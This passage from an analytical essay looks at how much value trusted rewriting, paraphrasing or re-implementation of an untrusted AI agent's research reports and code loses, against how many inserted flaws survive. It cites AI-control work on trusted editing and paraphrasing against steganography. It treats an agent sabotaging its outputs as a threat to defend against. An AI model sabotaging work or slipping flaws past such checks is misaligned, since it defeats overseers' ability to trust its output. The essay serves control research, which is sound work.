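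None of the scientists he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. They succeeded after visits, telephone calls or the arrival of someone who had worked on one. Even visits often weren't enough, because the laboratories with working lasers didn't fully understand their own lasers. One laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then considered insignificant. Another group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed and they gave up.

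Written instructions could also be too strict. One British laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes and got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which it found impossible. Electrodes filed roughly to shape had worked at another British laboratory, and lengths of aluminium banister rail had worked at an American one. Collins estimated that sharing this information could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

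Secrecy caused some of these gaps. The laboratories competed, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering more. A franker description could have filled those gaps, but even frank writers leave out details whose importance they have not recognized.

Intermediaries may make this worse. A web page titled *Collins* quotes Collins's 1985 book *Changing Order*, which reports that nobody built the laser successfully when their informant was a "middle man". A trusted rewriter who has never run the experiment is in a similar position. The comparison is only suggestive, since an AI agent's code and logs record far more of its work than a laser builder's notes do. The risk is therefore greatest when someone re-implements a program from a description without keeping the original code.

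An older example comes from reinforcement learning software. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared the training method PPO with its predecessor, TRPO. Both methods try to limit how much any one training step changes the model's behaviour, and people credited PPO's success to its simpler way of doing this. But the standard PPO program also contained nine details that the original PPO paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate.

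Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 models for each combination of method and details on three simulated movement tasks. The table shows the average rewards:

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with them | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |

On Hopper, the full version of PPO beat plain TRPO by 470 points. Without the details, PPO's lead was 99, so the details account for the other 371, or 79%. Adding them to TRPO instead raised its score by 423, or 90% of the original gap. By either measure, the details account for at least half of PPO's advantage on all three tasks.

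Someone who re-implemented PPO faithfully from its main idea alone would have got scores 15% to 17% lower, without introducing a single bug.

These details have been public for years, but differences between implementations still matter. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) found significant performance differences in nine games, even among the better PPO programs. It also repeated an earlier study and found that switching between supposedly equivalent programs could reverse that study's result.

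*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) found similar gaps in astronomy. AI agents tried to reproduce 13 papers, 11 of which contained an ambiguity that prevented a single definite reproduction. In one closely studied case, 12 workable analyses gave distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one recovered the published value of about 2.70. The agents could find settings and run well-defined procedures, but they did not reliably recognize why a setting mattered to a particular analysis. A sanitized report that gives every setting but omits the reasons for them could cause the same difficulty.

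### Who can judge research quality

Someone has to decide what counts as an insight and whether the next experiment is good. Language models can do this cheaply, but several studies, including two cited by Salunkhe and colleagues, suggest that they are poor judges of research.

In *Agent Laboratory* (2025), AI agents wrote 15 machine learning papers. Ten doctoral students reviewed three papers each and gave an average score of 3.8 out of 10. Automated reviewers gave an average of 6.1, slightly above the 5.9 average for papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference. This kind of automated reviewer had earlier predicted decisions on 500 conference submissions with 65% accuracy, compared with 66% for human reviewers, but that did not guarantee it could judge AI-generated papers. The agents had also used automated reviews to revise their papers, which may have tailored them to the automated reviewer's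 scoring. Each paper had only about two human reviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and it may be different today because the models date from 2024.

The choice of model can matter even more. *AI-Researcher* (2025) had five models compare 22 AI-generated papers with human papers on the same topics. The models rated each AI-generated paper from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and a paper counted as "comparable" if its average rating was at least −1.

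| Judging model | Average rating | Papers judged comparable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.53 | 18 of 22 (81.82%) |
| o1-mini | −1.09 | 12 of 22 (54.55%) |
| Claude 3.7 | −1.70 | 5 of 22 (22.73%) |
| o3-mini | −1.51 | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |
| Claude 3.5 | −1.58 | 3 of 22 (13.64%) |

GPT-4o and o3-mini differed by only about one point on average, but the cut-off at −1 turned this into a gap of 68 percentage points. In a check on 32 pairs of human papers, they had preferred the accepted paper to the rejected one 81% and 91% of the time. A model may therefore be able to choose the better of two papers without being able to tell whether either is good enough. For sanitizing, it is probably safer to ask a model which version better supports the next experiment than to ask it for a pass or fail.

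Even comparisons may fail for the most original work. *PRISM* (2026) found that human reviews gave accepted papers significantly higher novelty scores than rejected ones, but none of five automated systems did. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), no model reproduced the human distinction between papers chosen for talks and those chosen for posters. Conferences also choose talks for reasons other than quality, so this result doesn't prove that models can't recognize excellent work.

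Style can bias automated judges too. *LLM-REVal* (2025) selected 15 pairs of papers in which automated reviewers had scored the AI-written paper much higher than the human-written one. Human judges preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of comparisons and the AI-written one in 33.3%. An automated judge might therefore give a human editor's version of a report a lower score just because of its style.

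*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that model reviews correlated only weakly with human reviews but predicted some outcomes after publication better than human reviews did. However, it points out that citation-based measures may reward incremental work in busy fields over unfamiliar ideas, so this finding is little help in identifying overlooked insights.

Kirgis and colleagues used better-qualified judges. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers, and had spent months on the questions, to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but they relied on small or hand-picked datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

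Automated reviewers raised many of the same objections as the experts. But they listed the most serious problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. A model could similarly find every difference between two versions of a report without recognizing which one matters.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same problems, but newer models may do better.

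Human judgment is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Evaluators should therefore use at least two experts who have worked on the question. Models can help by searching a sanitized report for insights the experts have already listed.

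### Unfamiliar ideas and weaker rewriters

Average losses may understate the damage if a weaker rewriting model tends to replace the most original ideas. It might mistake an unfamiliar idea for an error and substitute a familiar one, such as by changing "the small models gained more because of their larger batches" to "the small models gained more because they have fewer parameters". Tests on ordinary reports could then miss the losses that matter most. A human editor who suspects sabotage also has a reason to cut anything odd, since sabotage may look odd.

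The evidence for this objection is indirect. Abdulhai and colleagues found that model revisions changed the meaning of essays more than human revisions did, and that the changes tended to go in the same direction. In scientific writing, *More of the same?* (2026) found growing similarity between papers and describes language models as a plausible contributor. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with AI assistance were closer to the typical language of their topics, but notes that a paper can use conventional language and still contain a new method or result.

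None of these studies follows an unfamiliar idea through a rewrite or compares weaker rewriters with stronger ones, so the objection is a plausible conjecture. The opposite could also happen, since a rewriter that doesn't understand a passage may copy it almost word for word.

Evaluators could test the conjecture directly. Experts would choose familiar and unfamiliar insights of similar length and prominence from the same reports, then a weaker and a stronger model would rewrite the reports. Suppose the results were:

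| Rewriter | Familiar insights kept | Unfamiliar insights kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Stronger | 92% | 84% | 8 points |

The weaker model's extra loss of 22 points on unfamiliar insights would support the objection. If both models lost 30 points more on unfamiliar insights than on familiar ones, unfamiliar insights would still be harder to preserve, but using a stronger rewriter would not help. Human experts should judge which insights survived, because a model might miss the same ideas that the rewriter failed to preserve.

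## Trade-off curves and where the results on trusted editing stop applying

A usefulness–safety curve plots how useful artifacts remain at each level of protection. A team can use it to decide how thoroughly to sanitize, because changing more of an artifact usually removes more flaws but also more of its value. However, a curve measured on short programming problems may be wrong for research.

### Drawing and reading the curve

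Evaluators start by choosing several ways of sanitizing, from leaving the artifact alone to rebuilding it completely. They then measure two things for each:

- **Remaining usefulness** is the payoff users get from sanitized versions of clean artifacts, minus the cost of sanitizing.
- **Remaining risk** is the share of known errors that survive when evaluators insert them into other copies and sanitize those.

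The two measurements need separate copies, or the benefit of removing an inserted error would count on both axes.

Suppose the team in the running example gets the results below. The values for the original, for no artifact, and for having its own researchers redo the work are unchanged.

| Option | Usefulness | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 42 | 100% |
| Light edit | 40 | 60% |
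| Thorough edit | 36 | 25% |
| Heavy paraphrase | 33 | 65% |
| Own researchers redo the work | 29 | 0% |
| Re-implementation | 27 | 5% |
| No artifact | 20 | 0% |

The team can discard any option if another is more useful and at least as safe. Both edits are safer and more useful than the heavy paraphrase. Redoing the work is safer and more useful than re-implementation, and it is as safe as having no artifact but more useful. The remaining four options form the trade-off curve.

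Each step along this curve loses more usefulness per percentage point of risk removed. Going from the original to the light edit loses 2 units of usefulness and removes 40 percentage points of risk, or 0.05 units per point. Going from the light edit to the thorough edit loses 0.11 units per point, and going from the thorough edit to redoing the work loses 0.28.

Choosing an option from the curve requires either a limit on risk or a way to weigh risk against usefulness. If the team can accept a risk of at most 30%, the thorough edit is the most useful option. The team could instead subtract a fixed amount from usefulness for each percentage point of risk. With a weight of 0.2 per point, the thorough edit scores 36 − 0.2 × 25 = 31, ahead of redoing the work (29), the light edit (28) and the original (22). With a weight of 0.3, redoing the work scores slightly higher than the thorough edit.

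The team can also mix options. Suppose it tests a medium edit with a usefulness of 37 and a risk of 45%. No single option is both more useful and less risky. But if the team gives a randomly chosen half of its reports a light edit and the other half a thorough one, the average usefulness is 38 and the average risk is 42.5%, both better than with the medium edit.

Evaluators should check that a difference is larger than the noise before discarding an option. Re-implementation is only 2 units less useful than redoing the work. In the earlier example with 400 artifacts, the 95% interval was 2 units on either side of the average, so a smaller test could easily rank these two options in the wrong order.

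Published experiments supply only a few points on such curves. The best-known work on trusted editing, part of the research programme described in Redwood Research's *AI Control*, measured usefulness as the share of short programming problems solved correctly. Editing by a weaker trusted model kept part of the stronger model's advantage. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) compared a light paraphraser with a heavy one. In 12% to 24% of summaries, the heavy one damaged details that mattered to decisions.

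### The risk–utility map in official statistics

Statistical agencies have used similar charts for decades. They promise to keep people's survey answers confidential but must also publish useful data. Removing names is not enough, because someone with a voter list or a marketing database could still match a record to a person. Agencies therefore alter the data, for example by grouping incomes into bands of $5,000 or adding random noise.

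*Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* (Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes, 2001) plots the results on an "R-U confidentiality map". One axis is the risk that an outsider learns something about an individual, and the other is how useful the data remain. Each noise level gives one point, and increasing the noise traces a curve.

Their first example uses an experiment on 64,998 records from a US housing survey. The experimenters added noise to the records, then used software to try to match 771 of the originals to their altered versions. Usefulness was 1/(1 + λ²), where λ² is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the data. This measure reflects how precisely someone could estimate an average from the altered data.

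As λ² rose from 0.0049 to 0.2333, usefulness fell from 0.995 to 0.81, then dropped to 0.10 at the next setting, λ² = 9. The share of target records that the software matched correctly stayed between about 10% and 17% throughout. Duncan and colleagues conclude that there was little point in raising λ² above about 0.2. An evaluator who tried only the lightest and heaviest settings would have missed this.

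The map also depends on what the outsider knows. In another example, Duncan and colleagues define risk as 1 divided by the outsider's mean squared error in guessing a person's value. If the outsider knows which altered record belongs to that person, the error comes only from the noise, so the risk is 1/λ². Keeping the risk at 5 or less requires a λ² of at least 0.2. If the outsider doesn't know which record it is, the risk is below 5 even without noise.

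The risk axis for sanitizing has the same weakness, because it depends on which errors the evaluators insert. A light edit will look very safe if they insert only misspelled commands and wrong units. They should publish the list of inserted errors along with the curve.

*A Framework for Evaluating the Utility of Data Altered to Protect Confidentiality* (Karr, Kohnen and colleagues, 2006) describes two ways to use these measurements. An agency can choose the most useful version of the data whose risk is below a limit, or it can discard every version for which another is both more useful and less risky, then choose from the rest. The second is more flexible because the agency can see how much usefulness it would lose with each reduction in risk before it settles on a limit.

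Karr later co-wrote a more sceptical paper, *Risk-utility paradigms for statistical disclosure limitation* (Cox, Karr and Kinney, 2011), which argues that weighing risk against usefulness is a powerful guide to thinking about the problem but not a sound basis for action. I think this warning applies to sanitizing too, because a curve makes a choice look precise even if the usefulness axis measures something the team doesn't care about.

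### General usefulness and usefulness for one analysis

*General and specific utility measures for synthetic data* (Snoke, Raab and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two ways of measuring the usefulness of synthetic data, which are artificial records that imitate real ones. General utility is how closely the overall distribution of the synthetic records matches that of the originals, and specific utility is how closely the results of a particular analysis match when it is run on both.

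Karr and colleagues explain why neither narrow nor broad measures are enough. A measure designed for one analysis may give a high score to data that are poor for every other analysis, without users knowing it. A broad measure avoids this problem but is usually imprecise, so it may give similar scores to very different versions of the data.

One of their specific measures compares confidence intervals:

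overlap score = ½ × (shared length / original length + shared length / new length)

An overlap score of 1 means that the intervals are identical. Suppose the original data give an interval from 8 to 10 for some effect. One altered version gives −12 to 30, and another gives 3 to 15. Both contain the whole original interval, so a measure that checked only for containment would rate them equally. Their overlap scores are 0.52 and 0.58, so the second version correctly ranks higher.

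But the scores are close, even though only the second version lets a user conclude that the effect is positive. The first doesn't show the effect's direction, so it would be nearly worthless to someone deciding whether to adopt a method.

General measures can also contradict each other. In *IdeaLens*, the paraphrased outlines shared under 1% of their five-word sequences with their source documents, so by that measure almost nothing survived. But paraphrasing lowered the outlines' similarity in meaning to those documents only from 0.79 to 0.76, compared with 0.26 by chance, which suggests that it removed very little. Neither measure shows whether a reader would make the same decision.

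For the agent's results table, a specific measure could be whether users still calculate a gain of 1.8 points after sanitization. A sanitizer that scrambled the batch sizes would score perfectly on this measure, even though users could no longer test whether batch size explains the gain. Evaluators should therefore use several specific measures, one for each decision that users are likely to make, and use general similarity to screen for obvious damage.

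The share of programming problems solved correctly is also a specific measure. It applies to someone who needs a short program that gives the right output. Whether it applies to research depends on how research differs from writing such programs.

### Work without an answer key

A programming problem usually comes with tests that act as an answer key. Research code may have some tests, but its user also needs it to be readable, fit in with other code and answer the right question. Two studies by METR show how much test results and usefulness can differ.

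In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes). Five AI models had written the patches for three open-source Python projects, and 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

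Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68%, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for this. On average, the adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some didn't solve the problem.

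The tests rarely made the opposite mistake of failing a valid patch. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found a valid patch for only one problem. So test scores overstated how many patches were ready to use. METR doesn't interpret this as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers can usually revise their work.

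An earlier and smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two other projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff, rather than maintainers, then reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to use. This included four that had passed every test:

| Problem | Patches with it, out of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|
| Too few tests of its own | 4 |
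| Missing or incorrect documentation | 3 |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 2 |
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 |

METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the 1.3 hours the tasks had taken people on average. It calls the estimates very rough. The projects were also large and had strict standards, but a team that plans to run a research script once may not care about its documentation.

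These results have a clear direction for the usefulness of a single version, since test scores make it look too high. The direction is less clear for the loss, because tests may overrate the original and the edited version by different amounts. Suppose 60% of the originals and 50% of the edited programs pass, so the tests show a loss of 10 points. Suppose also that half of the passing originals are really usable, or 30% of all originals. The true loss depends on how many of the passing edited programs are usable:

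| Usable share of passing edited programs | Usable share of all edited programs | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 0 points |
| 50% | 25% | 5 points |
| 40% | 20% | 10 points |
| 30% | 15% | 15 points |

An editor who tidies the code could produce the result in the first row, and one who deletes explanations and breaks conventions could produce the result in the last. Neither METR study included edited versions, so they don't show which is more likely. The fuzzing study of rewritten programs is more relevant because it showed that tests miss part of the damage to correctness. Editing could improve or worsen everything else that users value.

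### Longer work

The loss is probably larger for longer work. Longer documents lost more in round trips, and agents translated large programs less successfully than small ones.

Length could matter so much because each added section is another chance for an error. If a rewriter has a 99% chance of preserving each 100-line section, independently of the others, a 100-line program survives intact 99% of the time, but the agent's 2,000 lines survive intact only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). The true figure could be higher because errors often cluster in a few difficult artifacts, leaving more of the others intact. It could also be lower because long programs have connections between sections that short ones lack, which rewriting could also break.

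The METR studies seem to support this, but only weakly. In the 2026 study, the human solutions changed an average of about 17 lines, and roughly half of the models' passing patches were acceptable. In the 2025 study, the human solutions averaged over 500 lines, and none of the four passing patches was acceptable. With only four patches, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 60%. The studies also differed in their reviewers, projects and models, so length may not explain the gap.

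Length can occasionally help because a long report might repeat important details. If the 72.8% accuracy appears in the summary, the results table and the conclusion, a reader can recover it after a paraphraser changes it in one place. Details that appear only once, such as the remark about a run that improved after a restart, don't have this protection. The bias therefore has a likely direction for research reports, but experiments on short problems can't be used to calculate its size.

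### A rewriter who doesn't understand the work

A weaker model can often solve a short programming problem by itself, or at least recognize a sensible solution, but it may have no idea how to answer the agent's research question. When it replaces something it finds odd, it is therefore more likely to remove something useful from research than from a short program.

Suppose the agent succeeds on 60% of short problems and the trusted model succeeds on 30%. If the trusted model replaces a random third of the agent's solutions with its own, the edited set succeeds on

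⅔ × 60% + ⅓ × 30% = 50%

so editing loses 10 points and keeps two thirds of the agent's advantage. Now suppose both models work on research questions, where the agent still succeeds 60% of the time but the trusted model never does. The same editing gives ⅔ × 60% = 40%, a loss of 20 points. It still keeps two thirds of the advantage, but the loss has doubled. A report that an editor "kept most of the advantage" therefore means little unless it also says how well the editor does alone.

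A confused rewriter might instead copy what it doesn't understand, which would preserve more usefulness but also leave more flaws in place. The loss of usefulness could therefore be larger or smaller than on short problems. It is easier to predict that the trade-off curve as a whole will get worse, because a rewriter that can't separate wanted from unwanted content can remove more of the unwanted content only by losing more of the wanted content.

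The closest measurement comes from Peters and Chin-Yee, who compared medical summaries and found that specialists drew broad conclusions much less often than models did. This fits the idea that rewriters preserve content better when they understand it, but the specialists and models also differed in other ways. The proposed test of weaker and stronger rewriters on unfamiliar insights would be more direct, especially if evaluators also measured the remaining risk.

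### Rewriting only some outputs

An average can look good because most outputs never went through the rewriter. If the rewriter changes a share f of the outputs, and each of those loses L, then

average loss = f × L

Suppose a system rewrites 20% of its outputs and their average usefulness falls by 2 points. Each rewritten output then loses 2/0.2 = 10 points on average, so a team that plans to rewrite everything should not expect a loss of only 2 points.

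It should not assume a loss of 10 either, because the 20% may be unusual. In the housing experiment, the 771 target records, about 1.2% of the total, had unusual combinations of answers, and Duncan and colleagues note that this presumably made them easier to identify. The risk for a typical record was therefore probably lower. Similarly, if a team rewrites only outputs that look odd, these may contain unfamiliar ideas that are harder to preserve than ordinary ones, or they may be poor work with little value to lose.

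When the team rewrites only some outputs, the overall average understates the loss from rewriting everything, provided that rewriting would do some harm to the remaining outputs. The loss per rewritten output could be biased in either direction.

Evaluators can estimate the effect of rewriting every output by also rewriting a random sample of those the system would normally leave alone. If these lose 4 points each, and the 20% that the system normally rewrites lose 10 points each, rewriting everything would lower the average score by 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 points. At a minimum, evaluators should report the share of outputs that the system rewrote.

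### When a few artifacts are worth much more

A success rate counts every problem equally, but research artifacts can differ enormously in value. Suppose an agent produces 100 artifacts, of which 98 are worth 1 each and 2 are worth 100 each, for a total of 298. A rewriter preserves 96 of the ordinary artifacts and one of the valuable ones, and makes the other three worthless. It has preserved 97% of the artifacts but lost 102 of the 298 in value, or 34%.

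The same pass rate could accompany very different losses:

| Artifacts lost | Pass rate | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ordinary | 97% | 1% |
| 2 ordinary and 1 valuable | 97% | 34% |
| 1 ordinary and 2 valuable | 97% | 67% |

Unequal value does not by itself make the pass rate misleading on average. If the three failures fell on artifacts at random, the expected loss would be 3%, the same as the failure rate. Usually the rewriter would lose three ordinary artifacts, and in about 6% of cases it would lose at least one valuable one. The pass rate is biased only if failure and value go together:

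share of value lost = failure rate + covariance of failure and value / average value

The covariance is positive when valuable artifacts fail more often than ordinary ones. In the example it is about 0.93 and the average value is 2.98, so the loss is 0.03 + 0.93/2.98, or 34%.

In research, the covariance between damage and value may well be positive. Valuable reports might be longer, and longer documents suffer more damage. They might also contain more unfamiliar ideas, which rewriters might damage more, though this is a conjecture. The covariance could also be negative, since a breakthrough with one clear result could be easier to preserve than a routine report full of conditions. The sign will remain uncertain until someone measures damage and value on the same artifacts.

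A small random sample probably won't be enough, because a sample of 20 of these 100 artifacts would miss both valuable ones 64% of the time. It is better to have experts rate the artifacts before anyone sanitizes them, test all of the highly rated ones and a sample of the rest, and weight the results accordingly.

### When pass rates still rank rewriters

Pass rates might still be good enough for choosing between rewriters. A test can overstate usefulness and still rank the better rewriter first, just as a scale that adds 2 kilograms to everyone still shows who is heavier. METR makes a similar point about its 2026 results, saying they do not mean that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models.

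The reply holds if the errors in the measurement affect the rewriters in the same way. With unequal values, a higher pass rate also means more preserved value if failures are unrelated to value, or if the rewriter with the higher rate does at least as well on both the ordinary and the valuable artifacts. Otherwise the order can reverse:

| Rewriter | Ordinary artifacts kept | Valuable artifacts kept | Pass rate | Value lost |
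|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 of 98 | 1 of 2 | 97% | 34% |
| B | 93 of 98 | 2 of 2 | 95% | 1.7% |

Rewriter A passes more artifacts, but B is much the better choice.

The same can happen if one rewriter's passing work is less usable than another's. METR's maintainers reviewed 61 passing patches by GPT-5 and 60 by Claude Opus 4, so the two models' test results were almost the same. But METR found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

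Evaluators should also compare the two rewriters' pass rates at the same level of remaining risk, or plot both rewriters on the usefulness–safety chart. Pass rates alone would favor a rewriter that returned every artifact unchanged, since it would score 100% while removing nothing.

Even a correct ranking of rewriters doesn't show whether sanitizing is worthwhile. In the earlier example, sanitizing made sense only if it lost less than 11 units of value. A team that knows only which rewriter is better can't tell whether that rewriter loses 5 units or 15.

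## Adding the losses up into one estimate

To find out how much a rewriter loses in total, evaluators need to express every kind of damage in the same unit. The formula for value lost uses the payoffs of a single decision, which are hard to obtain for a hundred artifacts at once. Researcher-hours are easier, because people can usually estimate how long a mistake would take to put right. The calculation is then

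total loss = sum over kinds of damage (number of faults × hours lost per fault) + checking time − hours saved by improvements

Silent and visible errors need separate entries because a visible error wastes only the time needed to repair it, while a silent one also wastes the work that people build on it. Manufacturers make the same distinction. ASQ's *Cost of Quality (COQ)* separates the costs of checking, defects found before delivery, and defects found after delivery.

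### Two operations on 100 packages

Suppose an agent delivers 100 packages, each with a report, a results table and a program. The team would need 50 hours to do the work in each package itself, so the originals are worth 5,000 hours. Trusted rewriting gives these results:

| Damage from trusted rewriting | Number | Hours each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent code errors | 6 | 70 | 420 |
| Visible code errors | 21 | 5 | 105 |
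| Lost qualifiers | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Lost insights | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| **All** | | | **825 (16.5%)** |

When an error goes unnoticed, the team loses 70 hours, 20 on experiments that rely on the faulty program and then 50 on redoing the work. When an insight is lost, the team loses 50 hours on an experiment that the insight would have prevented.

Re-implementation gives a higher total:

| Damage from re-implementation | Number | Hours each | Total |
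|---|---|---|---|
| Outright failures | 15 | 50 | 750 |
| Silent errors | 3 | 70 | 210 |
| Checking the apparent successes | 85 | 4 | 340 |
| **All** | | | **1,300 (26%)** |

The two code-error rates for rewriting come from Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing study, in which 5.7% of rewrites had silent errors and another 20.7% had visible ones. All the other inputs, including the costs, are invented.

The first table also leaves out checking time, and the second leaves out lost qualifiers and insights. Adding 4 hours of checking per package to the first gives 1,225 hours, and adding the same 300 hours of lost qualifiers and insights to the second gives 1,600. Rewriting still loses fewer hours, but the gap shrinks from 475 hours to 375. If people do the rewriting or re-implementing, the total should include their time too.

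Improvements reduce the total loss. If the rewriter also fixes bugs in two originals, saving 70 hours on each, the loss from rewriting falls from 825 to 685 hours, or 13.7%. Evaluators should give both figures.

### Counting each fault once

It is easy to count the same repair twice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, describes making this mistake in an earlier measure of the time AI saves, which added the time spent redoing failed work to completion times that already included it. With a 30% error rate, the measure understated the saving by about 30 percentage points. In the tables above, the 5 hours for a visible error are the repair time, so a separate entry for repairs would count them twice.

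One deletion can also fit two categories. "Perhaps only for models under 1 billion parameters" is both a qualifier and an insight, and an evaluator who recorded the deletion under both would count 60 hours lost instead of 50.

The losses from two faults in one package can also overlap. A team that redoes a package because of a silent error may rediscover an insight that sanitizing had removed. If 6 silent errors and 4 lost insights are scattered at random over 100 packages, only about 0.24 packages would have both on average, so double-counting adds at most 12 hours to the estimate. It would add more if the faults clustered in the hardest packages.

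A use test already includes the effects of every fault on the team's next experiment, so evaluators can use its result in place of this calculation but should not add the two together.

### How much checking is worthwhile

Checking can consume most of the time that an AI system saves. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, studied professional tasks that took experts an average of 404 minutes. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast, but reviewing its work took 109 minutes, and experts preferred it to a human's work only 39% of the time. If an expert redoes the rest from scratch, the average time is

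4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI.

An extra check is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. In *Multi-Agent Coordinated Method-Level Refactoring of Rust Code* (2026), an AI reviewer examined code changes before the usual tests. The review added 5.6 seconds to each sound change and saved 8.8 seconds on each faulty one, so it saved time overall only if more than 5.6/(5.6 + 8.8), or 39%, of the changes were faulty.

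That threshold is high because the later tests would have caught the faults anyway. Checking for silent errors pays at much lower rates. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding a fault within V hours is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If an undetected fault costs c and a detected one costs R, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above

κ / (c − R)

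With c = 70, R = 5 and κ = 2 hours, the threshold is 2/65, or about 3.1%. At the 6% rate in the example, the best checking time is 2 × ln(6/3.1), or about 1.3 hours per package. Checking for that long would leave about 3 silent errors in 100 packages. The total time lost to errors, including the checking, would fall from 420 hours to about 363.

Checkers need an accurate estimate of the error rate to decide how much to check. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told that the rate was 30%, the model let no wrong figures through. When told that it was 3%, the model checked about 7 fewer of each brief's 9 figures and let an error through in 22.5% of the briefs. The experiment used only 40 briefs and one model, and the prompt stated the costs of checking and of errors, so people may behave differently.

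### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and recalculates the total. For trusted rewriting it gives:

| Change | Total hours | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 825 | 16.5% |
| Twice as many silent errors | 1,245 | 24.9% |
| Twice as many lost insights | 1,025 | 20.5% |
| Twice as many visible errors | 930 | 18.6% |
| Twice as many lost qualifiers | 925 | 18.5% |
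| 7 of the 21 visible errors become silent | 1,280 | 25.6% |
| Half of the silent errors never affect anyone | 615 | 12.3% |

The number of silent errors affects the estimate most, so evaluators should spend most of their effort on measuring it. The scenario in the second-to-last row is a realistic worry. The 21 errors were visible only because the programs in the fuzzing study came with tests, and research code often has few tests. Each error that becomes silent adds 65 hours to the estimated loss.

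The last row, the cost of a silent error, is hard to estimate because many errors have no consequences. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, multiply the cost of a consequence by the chance that an error leads to it. For a medical misdiagnosis, a $500,000 lawsuit with a chance of about 1 in 1,500 gives $333 per error. This leaves out the harm to the patient, so the true cost is probably much higher. An estimate for research should include the later work that an error spoils, even if another team does that work.

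Evaluators who can't agree on a cost can calculate the cost at which the decision would change. Let c be the hours lost to a silent error. Trusted rewriting then loses 405 + 6c and re-implementation loses 1,090 + 3c. The two are equal when

c = 685/3 ≈ 228 hours

Below that threshold, rewriting loses less time. The choice is the same whether a silent error wastes 40 hours or 150, so nobody has to settle which figure is right. Lijo calls this kind of threshold a break-even defect cost and applies it to a published experiment with consultants. Those who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting saved 11.5 minutes on one task, but their rate of wrong answers rose by 24.5 percentage points. Using GPT-4 was therefore worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes, to correct.

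### Carrying the uncertainty through

Several inputs are usually uncertain at once. Suppose the evaluators can give only these ranges:

| Entry | Number | Hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting: silent errors | 2 to 10 | 20 to 120 |
| Rewriting: visible errors | 11 to 31 | 2 to 8 |
| Rewriting: lost qualifiers | 5 to 15 | 5 to 15 |
| Rewriting: lost insights | 1 to 7 | 20 to 80 |
| Re-implementation: failures | 5 to 25 | 50 |
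| Re-implementation: silent errors | 0 to 6 | 20 to 120 |
| Re-implementation: checking | Every apparent success | 2 to 6 |

The simplest method combines all the lowest values, then all the highest. For rewriting, this gives a loss of 107 to 2,233 hours, or 2% to 45% of the value. The range is wider than it needs to be, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest together.

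Simulation gives a more realistic range. The standard source is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide for measurement laboratories, which covers calculations with any number of uncertain inputs and one result. The method has four steps:

1. Give each input a probability distribution. In this example, every value in a range is equally likely.
2. Draw one value at random for each input and calculate the total loss.
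3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
4. Report the average of the totals and the range that contains most of them.

Inputs that depend on each other need to vary together. The loss from a silent error is the same unknown for both operations, so each trial should draw it once and use that value for both.

With these ranges, rewriting loses an average of 825 hours (standard deviation about 280) and re-implementation loses 1,300 (standard deviation about 320). Rewriting loses fewer hours in almost nine trials out of ten. The team can therefore choose rewriting to limit the hours lost, even though it doesn't know whether rewriting loses 10% of the value or 25%.

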